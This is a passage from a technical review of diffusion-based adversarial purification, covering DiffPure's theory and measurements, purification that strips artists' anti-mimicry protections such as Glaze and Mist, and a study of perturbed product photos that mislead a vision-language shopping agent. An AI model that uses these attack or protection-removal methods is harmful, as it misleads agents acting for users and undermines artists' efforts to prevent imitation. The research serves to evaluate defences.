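Nie and colleagues proposed a purifier called DiffPure that does not search for a matching image. Time in a diffusion model runs from 0, the image, to 1, pure noise. The defender chooses an intermediate time t* and adds the corresponding amount of noise to the attacked image x_a:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}.$$

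Here ε is a separate draw of standard Gaussian noise for every pixel value, and β(s) is the rate at which the model adds noise at time s. The first term fades the image slightly and the second adds the noise.

DiffPure then runs the reverse process from t* back to 0. In a small step of length h, it updates the image by

$$x \leftarrow x+\tfrac12\beta(t)\,h\,\big[x+2s_\theta(x,t)\big]+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z,$$

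where z is fresh Gaussian noise. The network s_θ estimates the score, which is the direction in pixel space in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest. The network has learned from clean images with added noise, so each step moves the input towards something that a clean image could have produced. The classifier receives the final result. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs retraining, and the method assumes nothing about the form of the attack.

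On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly use t* = 0.1 with a noise rate that increases linearly, β(t) = β_min + (β_max − β_min)t. With the usual values for this kind of model, β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 20, the integral up to 0.1 is

$$0.1\times0.1+19.9\times\frac{0.1^2}{2}=0.1095,$$

so α is 0.896. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of √0.104 = 0.32. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.063. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make to any value.

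A measurement in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) supports this figure. After 100 of a diffusion model's 1,000 noising steps (t* = 0.1), the noisy images were on average 8.98 away from the clean ones in l2 distance on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Noise of 0.32 alone would give 8.9.

### Do the attacked images become more like clean ones?

Nie and colleagues offer a theorem in support of DiffPure. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the same for attacked images. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easy it is to tell samples of two distributions apart, and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The theorem says that

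$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0,$$

with equality only if p_t = q_t. More noise always makes the two populations harder to distinguish. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) gives the rate of decrease, which for this process is ½β(t) times the Fisher divergence, a measure of how much the scores of the two distributions differ.

The proof for discrete steps in *LoRID* (2024) shows where the difference goes. Noising step t → t + 1 satisfies

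$$D_{KL}\big(q^{(1)}_t\|q^{(2)}_t\big)=D_{KL}\big(q^{(1)}_{t+1}\|q^{(2)}_{t+1}\big)+D_{KL}\big(q^{(1)}(x_t|x_{t+1})\,\|\,q^{(2)}(x_t|x_{t+1})\big),$$

where (1) marks clean images and (2) attacked ones. The last term compares the two reverse steps, one that undoes the noise for clean images and one that undoes it for attacked images. Whatever divergence the noisy images lose reappears in this term. A reverse process fitted to attacked images would therefore restore the perturbations. DiffPure works, to the extent that it does, because it applies the reverse process for clean images to both.

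The theorem also covers only populations of images, not the individual images a classifier has to label. Suppose an attack turned every picture of a cat into a realistic picture of a dog, and every picture of a dog into a realistic picture of a cat. The populations of images before and after the attack could be identical, with a divergence of zero, and every label would be wrong. Small perturbations can't do this, but the example shows that a lower divergence doesn't guarantee correct labels.

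Yuezhang and Wei checked whether population distance predicts robustness in practice. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images. Purification lowered the FID between attacked and clean images. But for a sampler that runs only the reverse process, the FID rose from 0.150 to 0.201 as the number of steps increased from 20 to 150, while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. This makes the theorem a poor explanation of why some purifiers protect better than others, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which uses KL divergence rather than FID.

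### A bound on the distance from the clean image

A second theorem by Nie and colleagues limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. If the length of the estimated score never exceeds C_s/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\le\lVert\epsilon_a\rVert+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma\,C_s.$$

Here ε_a is the perturbation, γ is half the integral of β up to t*, and C_δ is

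$$C_\delta=\sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+4\log(1/\delta)}$$

for an image with d values. Both added terms grow with t*, so the theorem is an argument for keeping t* small.

The bound is never smaller than the length of the perturbation, so it can't show that purification brings an image closer to the original. It is also loose. For CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the middle term alone is 27.5, or 13.8 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly 13 times the length of a typical perturbation. *DiffSmooth* (2023) halves the constant for a purifier that runs only the reverse process, but the term would still be more than six times the length of the perturbation.

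### Choosing t*

The noise level, set by t*, must be high enough to remove the perturbation but low enough to preserve the features that identify the object. Nie and colleagues found that as t* increased, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. For example, with the same classifier, clean accuracy fell from 91.03% at t* = 0.075 to 89.02% at t* = 0.1.

The best noise setting depended on the attack, and was highest, at 0.15, for one that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values independently. For the other two attacks, Nie and colleagues give inconsistent values. Their main experiments use 0.1 for an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 0.075 for an l2 budget of 0.5, but their discussion swaps the two settings. The settings in the main experiments fit better with their explanation that stronger perturbations need more noise and that the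 l2 perturbation is the weakest of the three.

The choice of t* also depends on the task. For the eyeglasses classifier, a t* of 0.4 or 0.5 still gave a clean accuracy of almost 94%, presumably because eyeglasses on a large picture of a face remain recognisable under noise that would hide the subject of a CIFAR-10 image. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose one t* for all of them, which Zhang and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of this kind of purifier.

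### Noise hides the perturbation without erasing it

Since the noise in each pixel value is five times as large as the attacker's change, it may seem that the noise simply drowns the perturbation. But the perturbation is spread over 3,072 values in a particular pattern. In the DiffPure experiments of Yuezhang and Wei, PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255 had an average l2 length of 1.077, or 2.15 on the scale from −1 to 1. Noising shrinks this to 2.04. Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the perturbation stands

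$$\frac{2.04}{0.32}\approx 6.3$$

standard deviations out along its own direction. Someone who knew both the clean image and the perturbation could look at the noisy image and tell whether the perturbation was there, with fewer than one error in 1,000.

The perturbation is almost impossible to notice for anyone who doesn't know which direction to check. The noise has a length of about 17.9, which varies by about 0.23 from one draw to the next, and adding the perturbation increases the total length by about 0.12. The noisy image still contains the perturbation, and whether it returns after denoising depends on the denoiser.

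A simple model shows what a good denoiser does. Suppose that clean images follow a Gaussian distribution and vary with standard deviation s along some direction. Take two inputs that differ along this direction, and purify both with the same random noise. Solving the equations of the reverse process gives the factor by which purification multiplies their difference:

$$\frac{\alpha s^2}{\alpha s^2+1-\alpha}.$$

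With α = 0.896, the factor is 0.90 if s is 1, and less than 0.001 if s is 0.01. The denoiser therefore keeps a difference in directions where clean images vary a lot, because it could well be part of the image, and removes it as noise where they hardly vary, even when it is many standard deviations from the mean. If clean images hardly vary in off-manifold directions, this is the selective removal that the geometric account describes.

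Zhang and colleagues object that adversarial perturbations often differ from the Gaussian noise used in diffusion, so denoising removes only the part that resembles that noise. In the Gaussian model, this resemblance doesn't matter, because the factor depends only on how much clean images vary along the perturbation. But a real denoiser is a nonlinear network trained only on Gaussian noise, so the objection may partly apply to it.

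### Purified images are further from the original

Nie and colleagues describe their purified images as matching the clean ones. Yuezhang and Wei measured the distances to the clean images on CIFAR-10 for PGD perturbations at 8/255, using three sampling methods for the diffusion model. DDPM is the DiffPure procedure in discrete steps, 100 to add noise and 100 to remove it. The reverse-only sampler denoises the attacked image without adding noise first. DDIM replaces the random reverse process with a deterministic one.

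| Sampler | l2 distance from the clean image before purification | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 | 3.641 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 | 3.078 |
| DDIM | 1.080 | 2.810 |

Purification roughly tripled the distance. The structural similarity index, which is designed to match human judgements better than pixel distances do, fell from 0.965 to 0.796 for DDPM. On ImageNet, the l2 distance also rose, from 3.5 to 17.7.

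The increase depends little on the attack. When Yuezhang and Wei replaced the perturbation with random noise of up to 8/255, the distance rose from 1.004 to 3.598, almost the same as for attacked images. The noise in the forward process probably hides fine detail, which the reverse process replaces with plausible but different detail. A distance of 3.64 corresponds to a typical change of about 17/255 per value, compared with about 5/255 for the attack.

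Purification did bring images closer to the original when the disturbance was larger than this side effect. With random noise of up to 32/255, the distance from the original fell slightly, from 4.0 to 3.8. With noise of up to 128/255, it fell from 16.1 to 9.3. Purification therefore moves heavily noised images back towards the original, but not images with the small perturbations that most attacks use.

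### What happens when the noise stays fixed

Yuezhang and Wei found that the random noise caused about 170 times as much variation in the output as small changes to the input did. The difference between a purified attacked image and a purified clean image therefore comes mostly from their different draws of noise rather than from the perturbation.

To remove the effect of varying noise, Yuezhang and Wei fixed the random seeds so that every input received the same noise at each step. They then purified many slightly different versions of one image. Before purification, the versions lay on average 1.004 from their centre. Purification increased this distance to 3.282 with fresh noise each time, but reduced it to 0.241 with fixed noise. With fixed noise, the purified versions cluster around the purified clean image, which Yuezhang and Wei call the anchor point. The anchor point is some distance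 from the clean image, but a classifier can still recognise it in most cases.

The compression rate puts a number on this shrinkage. For a purifier f_ξ with its noise ξ held fixed, and a small change η to the image x₀, it is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\lVert f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-f_\xi(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert\eta\rVert}.$$

A lower rate means stronger compression. For DDPM with 100 steps, the average rate over random changes was 0.231. This average hardly varied with the seed or with the size of the change, for sizes up to 16/255.

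Nearly all of the reduction in the difference between the clean and perturbed images comes from the reverse process. With fixed noise, the noising process adds the same noise to both images, so it only scales their difference by a factor of about 0.95.

The rate is also higher than the simplest manifold picture predicts. A value of 0.231 means that 5.3% of the squared length of a random change survives. If the purifier kept 90 to 100% of the change's length in some directions and erased it in all others, it would have to keep about 160 to 200 of the 3,072 directions. This is close to the 216 directions that contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but several times most estimates of the dataset's intrinsic dimension. The purifier therefore either preserves more than the manifold or does not fully remove the off-manifold part.

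### Compression and robust accuracy

Compression should protect a classifier because it shrinks the region the attacker can reach. At a compression rate of 0.231, a budget of 8/255 at the purifier's input becomes about 1.8/255 at the classifier's. Yuezhang and Wei tested this by running PGD through the purifier with the same fixed noise during the attack and the test, so that the attacker faced a deterministic function. The table shows the compression rate and the robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for different numbers of diffusion steps.

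| Sampler | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.552, 0.1% | 0.420, 1.0% | 0.299, 8.6% | 0.231, 23.7% | 0.201, 35.3% |
| Reverse-only | 0.461, 0.6% | 0.355, 3.5% | 0.248, 18.5% | 0.195, 34.9% | 0.177, 43.0% |
| DDIM | 0.641, 0.1% | 0.499, 0.4% | 0.364, 2.2% | 0.281, 10.9% | 0.241, 15.6% |

For each sampler, stronger compression always gave higher robust accuracy. The results for all three samplers fall near a single S-shaped curve. Robust accuracy barely changes until the compression rate drops to about 0.3, and then it rises quickly.

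Yuezhang and Wei derived this curve from the classifier alone. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier without a purifier. If purification reduces every perturbation to 23.1% of its length, the system should resist the attack on exactly the images whose smallest perturbation is longer than 23.1% of the budget. With the distribution measured at the anchor points, this predicts a robust accuracy of 26.0% for DDPM, 40.9% for the reverse-only sampler and 10.6% for DDIM. The measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

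The prediction is too high for the two samplers that compress most. The paper gives two reasons for this. Accuracy changes steeply when the rate is near 0.2, so small errors matter, and the purifier doesn't compress all perturbations equally. The second reason seems more important, because the compression rate is an average over random changes, whereas an attacker can look for the directions that the purifier shrinks least.

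For ImageNet, Yuezhang and Wei predict a robust accuracy of 42.2% from a DDPM compression rate of 0.147. They leave the test to later work because a full PGD attack required too much compute. Another of their experiments suggests that the prediction is too high. In it, they fixed the noise and ran an attack that needs less compute and calculates gradients as if the purifier left its input unchanged. This reduced accuracy to 29.5%, and a full attack should reduce it further. The two setups may differ slightly, since their clean accuracies were 68.5% and 73.6%.

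The results also help to explain why Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of only 39.86% with a deterministic reverse process, compared with 70.64% with a random one. They suggested that randomness makes the defence harder to attack. But when Yuezhang and Wei fixed the noise for both deterministic DDIM and random DDPM, DDIM was still less robust, and it compressed less. In the Gaussian model above, a deterministic reverse process multiplies differences by the square root of the random one's factor, such as 0.1 instead of 0.01, so more of the perturbation survives.

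### Is the compression selective?

Yuezhang and Wei conclude that diffusion models compress off-manifold perturbations and largely preserve on-manifold ones. In their theory, two nearby images move closer together at every reverse step if they are near a point where the score field converges, meaning that its arrows point inwards from all sides. The convergence is strong in directions where clean images vary little and weak where they vary a lot.

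As a test, researchers followed a random perturbation through the reverse process. Each step compressed the perturbation strongly at first, then gradually less, approaching the level their theory gives for on-manifold directions. This is expected if the off-manifold part disappears first and the on-manifold part remains.

The slower compression of on-manifold changes is weaker evidence about the data manifold than it appears, because on-manifold directions are defined as those in which the score changes slowly, and the reverse process compresses these directions least. Any process that shrinks some directions faster than others would show the same slowdown, regardless of how those directions relate to real images. An independent test could use a dataset with a known manifold, such as the letters that Stutz and colleagues generated, and measure the compression of tangent and perpendicular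 changes separately.

They also acknowledge that compression in real diffusion models departs systematically from the Gaussian prediction, so the distribution of images near the manifold is probably not well described by a Gaussian. They studied only models that work directly on pixels. Latent diffusion models, which add and remove noise in a compressed representation, may behave differently.

### Randomness as a second source of protection

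Yuezhang and Wei found that the same purifier with fresh noise reached 71.9% accuracy under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT over 15 draws, far above the 23.7% with fixed noise. They call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to the attacker's difficulty in finding a good direction. A deployed purifier would draw new noise for each input, so an attacker could not normally aim at the exact noise used in the test. The 23.7% therefore measures how much compression contributes, not the deployed system's accuracy.

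Two noise seeds behave somewhat like two different models in a transfer test. When Yuezhang and Wei tested perturbations computed for one seed on another, accuracy was 77.4%. The perturbations for the two seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. EOT raised the similarity with the best perturbation for the test seed to 0.17. Both similarities are well above the 0.018 typical of random directions in this space, but far below 1, the value for identical directions.

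They explain the effect with a geometric model in which a perturbation fools the classifier only if its component along one adversarial direction exceeds a threshold. The successful perturbations of a given length therefore form a cap on a sphere. They tested this geometric model on the classifier without a purifier by gradually rotating perturbations from random directions to the PGD direction on 1,000 images. Accuracy usually dropped abruptly at some point in the rotation, as the geometric model predicts.

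In the cap model, an attacker who can't predict the noise misses the cap, and the protection should weaken steadily as the attack gets closer to the best perturbation. The observed attacks fit this, but none had a similarity between 0.2 and 1 with that perturbation. Only artificial mixtures of it with random noise fall in that range. These mixtures also showed that real attacks make use of curved decision boundaries, which the model leaves out.

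### Response maps of filters and diffusion models

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* examines purifiers one pixel value at a time. The procedure purifies an image ten times and averages the results. It then adds or subtracts 16/255 at random from every value, purifies and averages again, and repeats this with five noise patterns. Each value in the output receives one of three labels:

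| Label | Response to the five noise patterns |
|---|---|
| Purified | The output never changes by more than 2/255 |
| Smooth | The output always changes by more than 2/255 and in the same direction, although the noise had both signs |
| Sensitive | Anything else |

The paper interprets purified and smooth values as places where the purifier suppresses or redirects a perturbation. Filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models left sensitive values in similar parts of the image, and stronger purifiers left fewer. The method has no label for an exact reversal of the perturbation, and these tests used random rather than adversarial noise.

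Some of the labels for diffusion purifiers may reflect the purifier's randomness. On ImageNet, the distances that Yuezhang and Wei measured correspond to a typical change of roughly 10/255 per value. If most of this change is random, as it is on CIFAR-10, an average of ten runs still varies by about 3/255, which is more than the threshold. An error in the first average would also shift all five comparisons in the same direction and could make a value look smooth when the purifier had not responded to the input.

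The maps for simple filters don't have this problem because the filters are deterministic. These maps resemble those for diffusion models, which raises the question of how much purification depends on the manifold. One of the filters replaces each value with the mean of the surrounding 5 by 5 pixels. Averaging 25 independent values shrinks random noise to a fifth of its size, a compression rate of 0.2, which is slightly stronger than the 0.231 of DDPM on CIFAR-10. Yet the filter uses no information about natural images, and it also blurs clean pictures.

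A good purifier therefore needs more than a low compression rate. Yuezhang and Wei add that the classifier must still recognise the anchor points, a condition that a diffusion model meets better than a blur does. Their curve comes from three samplers of the same diffusion model and probably wouldn't hold for the mean filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can use a perturbation that varies slowly across the image, which the filter leaves almost unchanged.

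## How well does purification work when the attacker ignores it?

A diffusion purifier removes most of a perturbation's effect when the attacker didn't plan for the purifier. Blurring or JPEG compression often does the same. The purifier has a clear advantage when the attacker designed the perturbation to survive ordinary image processing, but it needs seconds or even minutes of computation per input.

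Some attackers have to ignore the purifier because the defender chooses it later. For example, an artist may perturb a drawing before publishing it, and a stranger who wants to copy the work then chooses a purifier. Here the artist is the attacker and the stranger is the defender. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that publishing a better-protected copy doesn't solve the problem, because an internet archive may still hold the old one.

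### Protected art and portraits

Someone can imitate an artist by training an image generator further (fine-tuning it) on a few of the artist's works. Hönig and colleagues tested three tools meant to prevent this. Glaze and Mist shift the compressed representation that the generator computes from an image, and Anti-DreamBooth raises the error of the generator's denoising network.

They tried four ways around these protections:

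- adding Gaussian noise to the images
- DiffPure, with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL as the purifier
- Noisy Upscaling, which adds noise and then runs a diffusion model made for enlarging images
- IMPRESS++, a more complex method that needs access to the inside of the generator

For each of ten artists, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected images and generated pictures for ten prompts. Five online annotators compared each picture with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Annotators would prefer the picture from the model trained on protected art 50% of the time if purification undid the protection completely, and close to 0% of the time if the protection held.

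Noisy Upscaling had a median score above 40% for every tool. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and for contemporary artists whose work was probably rare in the generator's training data (43.5%). Gaussian noise alone and DiffPure also weakened the protections considerably, and IMPRESS++ did not work significantly better than the simpler methods. Glaze was weak even without purification. With an ordinary fine-tuning script, annotators preferred the picture from the model trained on Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, whereas the original evaluation of Glaze implied at most 10%.

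Hönig and colleagues describe the output of their best methods as indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. That fits the results when annotators picked the best of the four methods for each picture, but the comparison model had only one attempt. With Noisy Upscaling alone, annotators preferred the pictures from unprotected art somewhat more often. The annotators were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part.

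*Fragile by Design* compares purification with simple filters more directly, using photographs of faces. It tests four protections against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes an image generator on a few photographs of one person. The perturbation budget was 0.05, about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The simple defence combined a bilateral filter and a guided filter, which smooth an image but keep its edges. GrIDPure, a variant of DiffPure, purifies overlapping tiles of the image several times with little noise. The table shows the share of 30 generated portraits in which software found no face.

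| Protection | Not purified | Simple filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | – | – | – |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| SimAC | 100% | 13% | 23% | 30% |
| DisDiff | 87% | 17% | 23% | 13% |
| HF-ADB | 13% | 10% | 17% | 26% |

By this measure, the filters did at least as well as DiffPure against all four protections. The differences are small, since ten percentage points is three portraits. All the figures also come from photographs of one person. DiffPure did better on image quality, and against Anti-DreamBooth it recovered more of the person's identity. The similarity between generated and real faces was 0.50 after DiffPure and 0.31 after filtering, compared with 0.44 for a model trained on unprotected photographs.

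### Protections meant to survive purification

HF-ADB puts stronger perturbations into the high-frequency parts of an image, because its developers expected these to be harder to remove. Traces of its ripple-like noise remained after purification, but the table shows that HF-ADB gave no protection even before purification. The same researchers then combined HF-ADB with SimAC and tested this on photographs of a second person. DiffPure reduced the share of generated portraits with no detectable face from 87% to zero.

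Mist and Glaze looked stronger than they were because their developers had tested them against poorly chosen purifiers. Mist's developers claimed that it resists DiffPure, but according to Hönig and colleagues they had tested it with an outdated, low-resolution purifier, and a newer one worked much better. Glaze's developers had tested a purifier that compresses the image with JPEG and then enlarges it with a diffusion model. Hönig and colleagues found that the enlarging step magnified the JPEG artefacts. The model had learned to enlarge images with added Gaussian noise, so they replaced the compression with noise to create Noisy Upscaling.

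Version 2.0 of both tools also failed against these methods. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues say protects against the specific attacks in their paper. The update can't protect images that artists have already published with an older version, and a forger can still look for a purifier that defeats it.

### A shopping agent

Web pages differ because the site's owner can change a perturbation after learning about the purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The agent had to choose a requested product from a picture of a shop page with five products. The attacker knew the agent's model but not its defence, and perturbed the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. At the budget of 64/255, the perturbation was visible but the products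 were still recognisable.

Each of the 60 pages had eight perturbed versions, and a defence was scored on how well it withstood the worst of them. Five versions used low-frequency perturbations. The attacker had optimised the other three to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. Without a defence, 43 of the 60 pages had at least one version that led the agent to the attacker's product.

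The diffusion purifiers differ mainly in how they set the noise. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds more noise to regions where the model's attention is high. DC-4 is a fast version with four denoising steps, and DC-4+ adds more noise to the rest of the page. SSNI estimates a noise level for each input, and DiffCAP adds noise until the image's features meet a stopping rule. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals. Clean cost is the drop in accuracy on unperturbed pages caused by the defence, in percentage points.

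| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3 [1.7, 16.7] |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6 [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1 [5.0, 20.0] |
| Colours reduced to 3 bits | 3.0 | 36.7 [25.0, 48.3] | not tested |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5 [45.0, 70.0] |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2 [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8 [70.8, 90.0] |
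| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 [75.0, 93.3] | 50.8 [38.3, 63.3] |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7 [43.3, 68.3] | 30.0 [10.0, 50.0] (20 pages) |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0 [18.3, 41.7] | 10.0 [0.0, 25.0] (20 pages) |

DC-4 kept more than twice as much accuracy as JPEG compression, and both lost the same amount of accuracy on clean inputs. The gap was similar on 273 further pages, where DC-4 kept 83.2% and JPEG kept 44.0%. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DC-4 kept 78.3% against the three hardened versions, while the best simple method that lost no more clean accuracy than DC-4 kept 28.3%. But another diffusion purifier, DiffCAP, did no better than JPEG.

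The comparison also favours diffusion because the attacker had prepared for JPEG, noise and blur but not for a diffusion model. Simple processing worked well against perturbations without this preparation. The five low-frequency versions succeeded on 41 of 60 undefended pages, but on only two after Lin and colleagues halved the photograph's resolution, compressed it as a JPEG and enlarged it again. JPEG and blur kept accuracy at 95.0% to 96.7% against an earlier attack with a budget of 8/255, but at only 28.3% to 31.7% against the hardened perturbations.

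In a test on photographs containing text, JPEG compression protected the model less well when the attacks included one hardened for stronger compression. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, compression at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against attacks hardened for qualities from 60 to 95. Adding an attack hardened for qualities down to 10 reduced this to 57.1%. Against the same enlarged set of attacks, accuracy was 87.6% with DC-4 and 22.8% with no defense.

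For the last column of the table, Lin and colleagues optimised new perturbations through each defence on the page being attacked. JPEG and noise lost most of their remaining accuracy, while the diffusion purifiers kept more of theirs. The diffusion figures are upper bounds because a stronger attack can lower them. On 20 pages, running the attack for 180 steps instead of 60 and adding a restart lowered the fixed-level purifier's accuracy by another 15 points.

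### Why diffusion does better than plain noise

The purifier with a fixed noise level does little more than add noise and remove it again, yet it kept 85.0% accuracy where plain noise kept less than half as much. The likely reason is that it can add far more noise. With the usual diffusion schedule, a noise level of 0.2 gives α = 0.658, so the ratio of noise to image contrast is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{\alpha}}=\frac{0.585}{0.811}=0.72.$$

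Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so this equals a standard deviation of 0.36, or about 92/255, on the scale from 0 to 1. The strongest plain noise in the study was 32/255. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.5 points, compared with 4.0 with the denoiser, and kept only 48.3% accuracy under attack. The denoiser restores enough of the picture for the agent to tolerate almost three times as much noise.

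The noise level also explains most of the differences between the diffusion purifiers. Accuracy under attack was 51.7% at a fixed level of 0.1, rose to 88.3% at 0.3, and fell to 81.7% at 0.4, where purification lowered clean accuracy by 15.5 points. SSNI's average level on the attacked pages was only 0.048, because its estimator treats a smooth perturbation as ordinary image content. A fixed level of 0.175 lowered clean accuracy by the same amount as SSNI, but its accuracy under attack was 18.3 points higher. DC's attention mask made no clear difference. Without it, DC-4's accuracy under attack was 84.2%, and the interval for the difference included zero.

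Purification can work even if most of the perturbation remains. Lin and colleagues report that a median of 91% of the low-frequency perturbations' energy was still in the product photograph after DC-4. The agent nevertheless chose correctly on most of these pages, so DC-4 must have disrupted the pattern that misled it.

### Fake speech

Simple methods do better in a test on sound. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) perturbed 600 recordings of synthetic speech to make detectors accept them as genuine. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and purified it with an image diffusion model fine-tuned on spectrograms.

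Each cell in the table shows the equal error rate without an attack, then the average over three attacks designed without regard to the defence. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | No defence | Gaussian noise | Quantisation | DiffPure | Gated purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
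| AASIST | 1.2%, 52.6% | 9.8%, 26.9% | 4.1%, 5.5% | 4.1%, 8.4% | 1.8%, 3.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3%, 22.7% | 1.7%, 22.6% | 2.2%, 14.6% | 3.2%, 8.1% | 1.7%, 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2%, 48.7% | 24.4%, 30.0% | 8.3%, 28.1% | 4.5%, 25.2% | 2.8%, 18.8% |

Quantisation, which rounds the sound wave to fewer levels, beat DiffPure on AASIST at almost the same clean error rate. It was less consistent, however. On Res-TSSDNet it beat DiffPure against both PGD attacks, but it raised the error rate under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 38.5% with no defence to 54.3%.

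A purifier can remove the faint traces of speech synthesis that the detectors rely on, along with the perturbation. Kayhan and Yan trained their diffusion model on both genuine and fake speech so that it would preserve these traces. Their own defence, the gated purifier in the last column, first purifies the recording lightly. If this lowers the detector's "genuine" score by an unusual amount, the defence purifies the original recording much more strongly. Otherwise it passes the original on unchanged.

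The gate flagged at least 90% of attacked recordings. It also flagged 2% to 5% of ordinary recordings for two of the detectors and 24% for the third. Kayhan and Yan chose the gate's settings using the same three kinds of attack, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

When the attacker knew about the defence, the gate flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings. On AASIST, quantisation had the lowest error rate under this attack, at 16.7%, compared with 25.0% for the gated purifier and 26.7% for DiffPure. On RawGAT-ST, the error rate was 13.3% for the gated purifier and 14.2% for both DiffPure and a simple band-pass filter. The attack used only 20 steps and computed its gradients as if the defence left the recording unchanged. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do better.

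### Transferred and frequency-based attacks on classifiers

DiffPure protects image classifiers better than simple filters do. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) reports that it performed well against perturbations computed on other models, while JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and Gaussian filtering performed poorly and also lowered clean accuracy. In *NatADiff* (2025), simple image transformations were enough to stop PGD, but DiffPure was a much stronger defence against most of the other attacks. Attacks that use a diffusion model to create the image can be more resistant to purification. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), purification reduced the success of one such attack less than that of the others tested.

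Attack success rates can be misleading because purification itself causes errors. In the *NatADiff* tests, DiffPure sometimes lowered a classifier's overall accuracy so much that the measured success rate of transferred attacks rose. Researchers also run DiffPure with very different settings. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) sets the noise at step 400 and denoises in a single step. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) uses a noise level of 0.15, equivalent to step 150 out of 1,000, and denoises in many small steps.

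Amerehi and Healy tested whether DiffPure works only on noise-like pixel changes. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase. Their attacks changed the magnitudes, the phases, the pixels or combinations of these. The table shows ImageNet accuracy averaged over five attacks that ignored the purifier.

| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
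|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 7.5% | 70.1% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B-16 | 80.5% | 0.9% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 0.01% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

After purification, the attacks lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.5 points and that of the two transformers by less than 2. The perturbations were mostly high-frequency for ResNet-50 and mostly low- to mid-frequency for the transformers. If DiffPure removed only fine detail, the transformers should have been harder to protect, so the result is evidence against DiffPure being just a compute-intensive blur. The evidence would be stronger if the study had compared DiffPure with an actual blur. The attacks also penalised the length of the perturbation instead of using a fixed budget, which may have kept the perturbations small and easy to disrupt.

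Amerehi and Healy also compare purification with adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 39.5% accuracy, while an ordinary one with the purifier kept 66.2%. The comparison favours the purifier, because the attacker optimised directly against the adversarially trained classifier but ignored the purifier.

### Clean accuracy and computing time

The clean accuracy lost to purification depends heavily on how the purifier handles the input. Many diffusion models accept only images of 256 by 256 pixels. When Lin and colleagues shrank photographs containing text to that size, DC-4 lost 35.7 points of clean accuracy on questions about the text. It lost 4.0 points when they used overlapping tiles at full resolution instead.

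Limiting the loss to 4.0 points required 20 purified copies of each photograph and a vote on the answer. When the scores of four copies were averaged instead, the loss was 10.8 points. At 1.41 seconds per copy on an H100 graphics processor, 20 copies take about 28 seconds. The original DC procedure, with 200 denoising steps, took 63.7 seconds per copy and was no more accurate on clean photographs when both versions averaged four copies.

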